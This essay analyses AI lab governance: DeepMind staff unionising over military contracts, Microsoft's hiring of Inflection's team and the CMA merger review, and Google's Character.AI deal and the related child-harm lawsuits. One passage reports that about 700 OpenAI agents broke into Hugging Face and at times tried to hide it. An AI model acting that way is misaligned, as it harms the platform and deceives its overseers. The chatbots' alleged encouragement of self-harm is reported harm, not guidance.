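Some of DeepMind's London staff began organising in February 2025, after Google removed the weapons pledge. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union. The CWU said that 98% of its members at the lab had voted for this, but the rest of the staff did not get a vote (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

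The organisers want Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 pledge. They also want an independent body to oversee ethics, and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders asked Google for a similar body before the sale, though the staff have far less to offer in exchange.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, says the unions asked the committee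 to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind responded that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union as well as those who didn't.

The staff had not yet voted at the start of December 2026. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the ballot was coming soon and would cover about 1,200 people in London, while WIRED put the number at roughly 1,000. Neither report gave a date for the vote. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google had meanwhile agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces.

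If the union won the ballot, Google would have to negotiate, but perhaps not about weapons. When the committee orders recognition, British law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers are relying on this, and Unite the Union requests recognition on the same three subjects in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. The union could raise military contracts during negotiations, but Google could decline to discuss them.

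If Google did agree to discuss the demands, the individual right to refuse work would be the easiest to make binding, because it could be written into each person's employment contract, which the employee could enforce. A promise not to sell to armed forces would be much weaker in a collective agreement, because British law presumes that such agreements aren't legally binding unless they state in writing that they are. The union would still give staff something the founders never set up, a permanent organisation that could notice a broken promise and protest.

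### Trust or structure

Hassabis spent years trying to protect DeepMind with legal structures but came to think they were the wrong approach. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted to make AI safe in a way that was "trustless", meaning it wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. After Google refused to let DeepMind go, he decided that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. He focused instead on "creating real trust" with the people who ran Google and on taking part in their decisions about safety.

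Boards meant to oversee AI labs have failed several times. DeepMind's ethics board met once, and Google's external advisory council lasted nine days and never met. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board depends on people to carry out its decisions, and they may not do so when a lot of money or a popular leader is involved.

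Turner answers that Hassabis had his seat throughout, and that the Pentagon agreement still contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement. He makes the same case as Turner in his essay "Trust is not Governance".

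The agreement is good evidence against relying on influence inside Google alone. If such influence could protect any limit, it should have protected this one, since the founders had asked for it in 2014 and DeepMind had publicly supported part of it in 2018. But it isn't known what Hassabis asked for in 2026. He may have argued for binding limits and lost, or he may have agreed with the contract. Agreement would fit the announcement he signed in February 2025, which called for companies to work with democratic governments.

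If Hassabis agreed with removing Google's later pledge, he may still have had influence but changed his mind. Depending on whether they trust his judgement, readers could think he had learned something since 2014 about competition between states, or that he had got used to his employer's interests. A written ban is meant to make it unnecessary to decide between these explanations, because it binds the person who asked for it as well as the buyer. DeepMind's ban doesn't seem to have done this in practice. Its founders were best placed to enforce it, and Hassabis, who was one of them, had helped to remove the later pledge.

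It is much less clear that a board would have stopped the agreement. The ethics board that Google accepted in 2014 reportedly had power only over AGI, so Google could have told it that a contract for Gemini was outside its remit. The nine-member board in the 2016 term sheet would have had a better chance, but its three independent directors would have had to decide whether to defy the US government when the company that funded the lab would bear the consequences. Some directors would have refused to sign, but others would have thought that refusing was irresponsible.

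The other AI companies' choices don't settle whether independence would have made a difference. Anthropic, which no larger company owns, refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the consequences, while OpenAI, which a nonprofit ultimately controls, signed. Both had unusual structures intended to protect a mission, so such a structure evidently isn't enough. Anthropic's leaders wanted to refuse and had no parent company to overrule them, but it is unclear how much each of these mattered. An independent DeepMind under Hassabis might well have signed.

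Turner's own proposal was more modest than a board with a veto. He suggested a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, that could delay a contract by at most ten days. Management could have overruled it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have had to disclose this. Hassabis's objection to boards applies less to such a body, because its members would only need to record their advice, rather than find the courage to defeat the company in a crisis. The body probably wouldn't have changed the agreement with the Pentagon, but Google's researchers would have learned about the agreement from their employer.

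Influence that comes from a senior post can also be lost when the person leaves it. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind two months after Turner left. He may have as much influence in his new post at Alphabet as before, but the staff who want to restore the weapons pledge now have to persuade someone else as well.

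## Microsoft and Inflection, 2024

Suleyman left Google in early 2022, after years of trying to win independence for DeepMind, and started Inflection, where he could choose the legal structure. He and his co-founders made it a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Two years later, he and almost all his staff were working for Microsoft, which is not a public benefit corporation.

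### A lab with a public purpose

Inflection raised $225 million in 2022 and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, at a valuation of about $4 billion. Its investors included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. Hoffman and Schmidt had attended the only known meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Much of the money was for computers. According to the CMA, Inflection worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it described as "one of the largest computing clusters in the world".

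Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot, in May 2023. It promoted Pi as a teacher, coach and confidante, and trained it for emotional intelligence, meaning a warm, attentive way of talking. The CMA knew of no objective way to measure this. Inflection reported about six million monthly users in March 2024, but unlike many competitors, it had not managed to significantly increase or sustain its user numbers.

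Inflection was vocal about safety for a company of about 70 people. In May 2023 Suleyman signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July Inflection and six other companies, including Microsoft and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House to have experts test new models before release and to protect those models from theft. Inflection published a policy on frontier safety before Britain's AI summit that November. Suleyman also argued in his book *The Coming Wave* that societies needed to learn to contain AI before it spread beyond their control.

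These were public statements and internal policies, the two weakest forms of promise. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation had more legal weight, but it bound only Inflection's own directors and did not forbid them from licensing the company's technology to a company with no public benefit purpose.

### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024. Inflection released its best model, Inflection 2.5, on 7 March, and on 19 March Microsoft announced that it had hired the people who built the model.

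Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection was not an option. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want a second one, Pi's users, or another trademark. It offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters.

The licence covered Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement, including everything relevant to building models and chatbots. Microsoft said it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

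Microsoft made its job offers conditional on Inflection and its shareholders agreeing not to sue over the hiring. For a short time, Microsoft therefore needed signatures from the board and investors of a public benefit corporation, and this was probably the best chance anyone had to ask for a safety term. They could have asked Microsoft to apply Inflection's safety policy to whatever the team built next, or to publish the results of its safety tests. No such term appears in any public account of the deal. The CMA removed many commercial details from its published decision, so one could exist, but Microsoft and Suleyman would have had good reason to mention it since.

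The investors got their money back. Hutchinson's figures for the licence and the waiver add up to $650 million, the total The Information reported in the week of the deal. According to press reports, early investors received about 1.5 times what they had put in, and later investors about 1.1 times. If Inflection had received the full $1.5 billion in cash, Microsoft's payment alone could not have covered these returns. Inflection may also have returned unspent money, or received part of the investment as computing power.

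Hoffman had interests on both sides of the deal. He had co-founded Inflection and sat on its board, and he was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in it. He also sat on Microsoft's board. He said publicly that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. They apparently did, so the people best placed to challenge the deal had little reason to.

### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

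The CMA's own merger-spotting staff identified the deal as worth investigating. The companies failed to meet some of the CMA's demands for information, which stopped the statutory clock for about a month. The CMA opened its formal investigation on 16 July 2024.

The authority can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, an enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so it doesn't have to be a company. But acquiring "bare assets" is not enough, so a firm that only hires engineers on the open market and rents computers has not acquired an enterprise.

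The test for telling the two apart comes from a 2015 Supreme Court case. Eurotunnel had acquired ships from SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry operator, and many of SeaFrance's former employees went back to work on them. The court upheld the finding that this was a merger. Under the court's approach, the authority asks whether the buyer got more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately, and whether the extra value came from their earlier operation together.

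Inflection's team passed this test easily. Its members arrived at Microsoft with established projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Copilot immediately. Microsoft couldn't have got that by hiring the same number of equally good strangers. The CMA concluded that the former Inflection team had continued at least its consumer work inside Microsoft. Microsoft disagreed on several grounds:

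| Microsoft's objection | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|
| Employees resigned one by one, and no minimum number had to accept | The core of the team moved, whatever the legal mechanism |
| The licence only protected the new employees from lawsuits | Microsoft still obtained almost all the staff, their know-how and the intellectual property |
| Inflection's consumer and business products were inseparable, and Microsoft had not continued the combined business | Part of a business's activities is enough |
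| Inflection kept Pi and owned its technology | Technology in this field soon loses its value without a team to develop it |

The first objection is the strongest, because people are free to change jobs and a rule that treated every hiring spree as a merger would hurt workers. But Microsoft paid for a waiver covering the whole group, and Inflection then needed help from its former employees to keep operating. Companies that lose a few engineers to a competitor don't usually need such help.

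Microsoft counted as the acquirer because it ended up in control of the team's activities. The CMA called what Microsoft had acquired the "Target Enterprise" and treated the remaining company, still named Inflection, as a third party. A founder negotiating an independence promise could similarly have the contract define the lab as its team and their work, rather than as a company, so that the promise would still apply after the team moved.

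The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's revenue was too small for the ordinary turnover test, so the CMA used an alternative, under which the two businesses together must supply at least 25% of some product in Britain and the deal must increase that share. The CMA measured shares by British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, and included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The combined share was 60% to 70%, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed at most 5 percentage points.

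Microsoft argued that a group of employees can't have a market share, because they don't own a chatbot. This is true on a strict reading of the legal form. The CMA answered that the same people had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and were now doing so through Copilot.

### Why the deal was cleared

After deciding that it had jurisdiction, the CMA considered whether there was a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition, first in consumer chatbots and then in the models they run on.

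Pi's competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and they could easily copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection was also in the early stages of offering its models to businesses. None of the potential customers who had talked to Inflection named a feature that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers. On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal without a second, more detailed investigation.

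Inflection's weakness in the market therefore made its deal easy to approve. A lab with very few customers could expect the same result even if its safety practices were the best in the industry. The CMA mentioned safety only as one way to assess a model, alongside response time and the user interface. It had no reason to ask what would happen to Inflection's public purpose, since its primary duty is to promote competition. British ministers can intervene in mergers on a few other grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, but an AI lab's safety mission is not one of them.

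### The reviews in Brussels, Bonn and Washington

The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger, but it never judged the effects. Inflection's revenue was below the European thresholds, so the Commission could review the deal only if member states asked it to, and seven had. On 3 September 2024, the day before the British decision, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter later that month.

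Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached a similar result in November 2024. It decided that hiring almost all of a company's staff and licensing its technology could count as a merger under German law. But Inflection had not done enough business in Germany before the deal, so the office had no jurisdiction.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid merger review. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the deal.

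The European authorities mostly agreed that Microsoft had acquired a business, and none attached a condition. They were all assessing the deal's effect on competition. Even if the CMA had found a problem, it would have looked for a way to restore competition, such as a wider licence for rivals, which might have spread Inflection's models to companies with weaker safety rules.

### What became of Inflection

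Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement, and a new management team followed in May 2024. The company turned to business customers, offering Inflection 2.5 through licences and through cloud services, including Microsoft's. In November, White told TechCrunch that Inflection had stopped competing to build the next generation of models. By then it was buying small software companies.

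Pi remained with Inflection, along with its users and their data. On 26 August 2024 Inflection announced that it would limit how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its computers, and that users would be able to export their conversations. Microsoft cited Inflection's plans for Pi to the CMA as further evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future. This was true, but Inflection was limiting use of its main consumer product and making it easier for people to leave. Almost everyone who made Pi went to work on Copilot, and nobody had to ask Pi's users, who had signed up for a confidante, whether they minded.

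The deal did not change Inflection's legal form, so its new directors still have to weigh its public purpose. But Inflection is now a business software company. It wrote its frontier safety policy for a company that trained frontier models, and White gave up training them. The public purpose may still affect which customers Inflection takes or how it treats Pi's users, but it has no legal effect on the models that Suleyman and Simonyan build at Microsoft, which are much more likely to be dangerous.

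### Suleyman's team at Microsoft

Suleyman first ran Microsoft's consumer AI, including Copilot. Microsoft had agreed with OpenAI not to pursue AGI on its own, which limited what he could do, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Microsoft renegotiated the agreement in October 2025.

The limits in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft held back what Suleyman's team could build for about a year and a half, which is more than any of Inflection's safety commitments is known to have done. OpenAI had commercial reasons to enforce the contract, and Microsoft could not simply replace its managers. A safety promise might have worked just as well if an equally motivated outsider had backed it.

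Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman on 6 November 2025, a few days after the new terms took effect. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Simonyan and other leading researchers at Microsoft AI would shift their work to it. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance. The "humanist" version is meant to stay controllable and serve humanity.

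Suleyman said that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission". This is a stronger commitment than most of his competitors have made, since it accepts that Microsoft's models may be less capable. It was also convenient for Microsoft, which was starting late, because a lab that is behind gives up less by promising not to race. Microsoft will give up more by keeping the promise if it catches up.

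Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026, leaving Microsoft freer to find other partners, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). In September, Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI and led the company's model development, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). His team had released models for reasoning, coding, images and speech. He was therefore directly responsible for how Microsoft trained its own models, which was more responsibility than he'd had as head of a consumer products division.

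### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts for its future models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft worked on it for five or six months, consulted experts, and gave the public six weeks to comment.

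BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the main rules. Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. A model must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it completes its task. This last rule addresses a problem seen in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot".

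In the code, Microsoft also asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude instead expresses deep uncertainty about whether Claude could be sentient or have moral status. Suleyman thinks this is dangerous and warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). His worry is understandable, since people may hesitate to switch off something they believe can suffer. But it doesn't show that Microsoft is right about consciousness, and a company can train a model to accept shutdown while admitting that it doesn't know whether the model is conscious.

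Suleyman's position is a little surprising from someone who built Pi. Inflection wanted people to confide in the chatbot and marketed it mainly on its emotional intelligence. A company can make a friendly chatbot without thinking it has feelings, but users may be less careful to separate friendliness from feeling. Microsoft asked the public how its AI should treat someone in a sensitive state, and whether it should respect a user's boundaries. Inflection's team presumably had to think about both questions every day.

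The code is a weak promise of independence. It is an internal policy that Microsoft can change. The rules that BNN Bloomberg describes govern how the models behave, whereas DeepMind's founders had asked Google to limit its own use of the technology. A model that always obeys its chain of command is safer in one respect, but it will also obey when the people at the top make a bad decision. The code applies to Microsoft's own models, but Microsoft's products also run on models from other companies.

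The code has one practical advantage over an ordinary policy. Suleyman says Microsoft will use it to train models, so dropping a rule will require some work, and users may notice the difference. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule, and Microsoft can train its next model differently.

Suleyman has also called for outside checks, telling Herrera that the leading labs should coordinate on safety by disclosing their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He wouldn't say whether Microsoft was involved in a safety pact that Sam Altman had hinted at. He listed several obstacles to a proposal to place independent evaluators inside the labs, starting with the difficulty of finding a neutral third party. He already had experience with outside oversight at DeepMind Health, where he recruited a panel of nine outsiders and gave them generous access. The panel closed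 when Google took over the work.

### Whether a mission can travel with people

The CMA found that Inflection's product mission moved to Microsoft with the team. Microsoft was willing to pay for the team's plans for consumer AI, so the team didn't need a contract to protect those plans.

The evidence on the safety mission is thinner. Suleyman's concern about control is recognisably the same as in 2023, and he now has far more computing power and a much larger company behind him. Someone who wanted his ideas to influence AI might reasonably prefer him at Microsoft than at a struggling start-up with a good charter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to share his concern about control. The day before Microsoft published the code, Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* that Nadella was making the same argument.

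The arrangement hasn't been tested, because Microsoft's leaders wanted the code of conduct, which appeared two and a half years after the deal. If Nadella or a successor wanted to release a less controllable model in 2028 because it would sell much better, Suleyman could argue or resign. But no known term in the 2024 deal would let him block the release, and Inflection's directors would have no say. His less famous colleagues would be in a weaker position, since Microsoft would miss them less.

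Stronger terms were available, and the employment contracts would have been the best place for them because they apply to future work. Senior American executives often negotiate a right to leave with a large payment if their employer substantially reduces their role. Suleyman could have asked for the same right if Microsoft abandoned an agreed safety policy, and for permission to explain his reasons publicly. These terms wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from abandoning the policy, but they would have made doing so more expensive and harder to hide.

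Microsoft might not have agreed. Inflection was losing the competition for users and its team wanted Microsoft's resources, so its founders had less bargaining power than DeepMind's had in 2013, when Google and Facebook both wanted the company. Suleyman may also have concluded from his years at Google that legal safeguards take a lot of time and don't work. Hassabis had come to roughly the same view, and the Pentagon agreement later showed the risk of holding it.

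### How the form spread

Other companies soon made similar deals. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, in June 2024 and licensed its technology, and Google made its deal with Character.AI in August. The sums then grew much larger:

- In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on superintelligence. Scale laid off about 14% of its staff the following month.
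- In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.
- In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq said that it would continue as an independent company.

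These companies sold data, software and chips, and their founders had less reason than DeepMind's to ask for safety terms. But the deals made this type of arrangement familiar, and a lab with a safety mission can now expect a buyer to suggest it. The employees who stayed at Windsurf got an interim chief executive on a Friday and a new owner the following Monday. A safety policy at such a company would have depended on whether the new owner wanted it.

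Regulators have responded slowly. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using these deals to avoid merger review, and its top antitrust official criticised the deals more sharply in March. In Europe, some countries have given their authorities power to call in deals below the usual thresholds, which lets them refer those deals to the Commission despite the Illumina ruling. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved. Britain needed no new law, because the CMA had already decided that a team with its know-how could be an enterprise. A buyer that hires a whole lab must now expect questions about market share in several countries, but it can answer them without discussing the lab's safety policy.

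## Google and Character.AI, 2024

Less than five months after Microsoft hired Inflection's team, Google made a licence-and-hire deal with Character.AI. The start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021, by most accounts because it wouldn't release their chatbot. They wanted independence so they could take a risk that Google had refused, whereas DeepMind's founders had wanted it because they worried about what a large company might do with AI.

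### The chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. At Google, he and De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue and stories to hold open-ended conversations. In 2021 they asked to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to allegations summarised in *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, but Shazeer said much the same in an interview after he left, complaining that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

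Some Google employees worried that users would read too much into a chatbot's words, because people assume there is somebody behind language they can understand. The argument came from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a well-known paper on large language models. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, had left Google a few months earlier in a bitter dispute over the paper. Google's caution was therefore rather selective, since it objected to the paper's publication but shared the worry when its own reputation was at risk.

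Google encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left in November 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public about a year later. App stores listed it as suitable for children aged twelve and over.

This case counts against the idea that independence generally makes a lab safer. Independence lets a lab's leaders do what they want, and Character.AI's leaders wanted to launch a chatbot. But Google's caution, which had put it at little disadvantage in 2021 when no competitor had a popular chatbot, didn't last. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google released its chatbot Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA. Google initially limited Bard to adults, so it was still more careful than Character.AI, but competition had made it willing to release the technology.

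### The terms of the deal

Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in May 2023. In exchange it received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Character.AI was then worth $1 billion on paper. On 2 August 2024 it announced a much larger agreement with Google, with a reported value of $2.7 billion:

- **The licence.** Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology, as Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, reported.
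- **The people.** Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with some of the research team. About 30 of the company's 130 employees moved, mostly those who trained models or worked on voice.
- **The investors.** They were to sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*. Employees reportedly got the same price for shares they already fully owned.
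- **The loan.** Google gave up its convertible note, and says it has no stake in the company.

According to the company's announcement, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, the licence covers Character.AI's "current" technology, not the models Shazeer later built at Google. The licence was "non-exclusive", but the defendants said at a court hearing in April 2025 that Google was the only company that had one.

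The deal is not publicly known to have included any promise of independence or safety commitment. The founders had no obvious reason to ask for one, since they had left Google to escape its restrictions and were now choosing to go back. Character.AI's users might have benefited if Google had made part of its payment conditional on the start-up protecting children better, but nobody in the negotiations represented those users, and the investors were about to sell.

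Fortune (2026) reported that Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini and De Freitas a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google had refused to launch their chatbot in 2021, and three years later it gave Shazeer a leading role in its most important AI product. This suggests that Google wanted his ability far more than it objected to his judgement about when to release a chatbot. It doesn't show that Google had stopped caring about safety, because a senior engineer there still has to follow its launch rules.

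### The Justice Department's inquiry

Sisco reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department had begun examining whether Google structured the agreement to avoid formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage, and nobody had accused Google of wrongdoing in it. The department can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the companies didn't have to report it in advance. Google said it was happy to answer regulators' questions and that Character.AI remained a separate company.

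The department doesn't appear to have announced any outcome. In September 2026, Stanciuc reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department was asking the same question about Nvidia's agreement with Groq. Like the British review of Microsoft and Inflection, the Character.AI inquiry concerns competition, not the safety of Character.AI's users.

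### The company left behind

Most of the staff stayed, and Dominic Perella, the general counsel, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. In October 2024 Perella told the Financial Times that Character.AI would stop trying to build frontier models, because even a well-funded start-up could hardly afford to train them. Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, took over in June 2025. By October 2026 Colin Adams was chief executive, the third person to run the company since Shazeer left.

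Character.AI switched to open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to download, and trained them further for its own purposes. In a court declaration, Adams described this as a way to cut costs. 404 Media reported on the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises it. The company had spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It cut its computing costs to about $7 million a month in 2026 but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Many employees quit because they doubted the company would survive.

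Google therefore left Character.AI to make the chatbots safe after it had lost its founders and many of the people who knew how to train its models. The company also needed money. It added advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026. Both tend to reward keeping people in the app longer, which is an uncomfortable incentive because the main complaint about the product is that children can't stop using it.

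### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. Another character claimed to be a licensed therapist. Setzer withdrew from his family, quit the school basketball team and paid for a monthly subscription. His real therapist, who didn't know about the app, thought social media was causing his problems. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

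His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son had died about five months before the deal, so her case against Google depended mainly on its earlier dealings with the founders and their company.

The first was that Google had made a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, the maker of a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the part into a product and this made the product defective and harmful. Garcia alleged that Google engineers invented the underlying model at Google, and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge said it would not be enough if Character.AI merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the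 app, and the judge allowed the claim to proceed.

The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Garcia would have to prove that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Carelessness about warning signs or selling a routine service wouldn't be enough. The judge thought Google's research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists just by letting them use its site like everyone else. The judge distinguished Google's cloud services, which Garcia said it had tailored to Character.AI's needs, from a social network open to anyone.

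The founders were harder to sue in Florida because neither lived there. Garcia argued that the company was their "alter ego". She would have to show that they dominated it so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. She alleged that they had set it up to avoid Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then gone back to Google and left "a shell of a company". The judge didn't decide whether this was true, but gave Garcia's lawyers time to gather evidence and said the founders could renew their objection after 90 days.

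In her ruling of 21 May 2025, the judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let the product claims proceed because, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

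The ruling let Garcia sue Google on these theories, but she still had to prove them. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge couldn't yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to fix the problems. If Google reasonably believed the problems had been dealt with, it may not have had the knowledge the claim requires.

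Google's refusal to launch LaMDA, probably its most responsible decision in this story, had become evidence against it. Google's research into the dangers of its product would not have made it liable by itself, though a cynical company might see the case as a reason to do less such research. Garcia's claim also depended on Google helping the founders build a similar product after it had identified the danger, and Google could have avoided that by selling its computing power to someone else.

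### Who answers for harm after the deal

Google's defence was that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. This defence gave Google a good reason to stay out of Character.AI's safety decisions. If it had sent engineers to retrain the chatbots or insisted on stricter rules for children, a plaintiff could have cited that as evidence that Google helped design the product. A company that buys a start-up outright has less to gain from staying out, because it is clearly in charge. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore leave a product with less supervision than an acquisition would, even when the large company is the more careful of the two.

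Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit and others from families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. They did not disclose the terms. In one case, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The settlements meant that no court would decide in these cases whether Google had supplied a defective component or knew about the danger. Google presumably thought it was worth paying something to end the lawsuits, but companies often settle cases they expect to win, especially when a trial would be painful to watch.

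Kentucky sued the same month over harm to children. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported on an unredacted version of the complaint, which describes conversations in 2025, after the deal. The circumstances of these conversations are unclear. Google again said it had played no role in developing the products.

That defence is probably stronger for 2025 than for 2023. Google had given up its convertible note, the founders no longer worked at Character.AI, and the start-up was moving to other companies' models. The deal gave Google the people it wanted and may also have reduced its responsibility for the chatbots' later behaviour.

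The form of the deal also affected whether people harmed by the chatbots could be compensated. If Google had bought Character.AI's shares, the start-up would have kept its legal liabilities, and Google, as a rich owner, would have been embarrassed to let it go bankrupt while grieving families were suing it. Instead, much of Google's money went to shareholders, and Character.AI, which still ran the chatbots, was running out of cash. Anyone harmed after August 2024 has a much clearer claim against Character.AI than against Google, but Character.AI may not have enough money to pay.

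### Why the rules for children changed

Character.AI tightened its rules for young users several times after the deal. None of these changes is known to have come from the deal's terms, and most followed lawsuits or questions from officials.

| Date | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2024 | App stores stopped listing the app as suitable for twelve-year-olds | Unclear, though it happened around the time of the deal |
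| October 2024 | Links to a suicide helpline, reminders after an hour of use, and clearer warnings that characters aren't real | Garcia's lawsuit, filed the same week |
| December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for under-18s, and plans for parental controls | A second lawsuit, filed in Texas that week |
| November 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Regulators, press coverage and further lawsuits |

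The lawsuits probably at least made Character.AI move faster, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused the changes, because the company may already have been working on some of them. Futurism noted that the company's spokesperson responded to the May 2025 ruling by pointing to its recent safety updates, which it had issued after news of Garcia's lawsuit.

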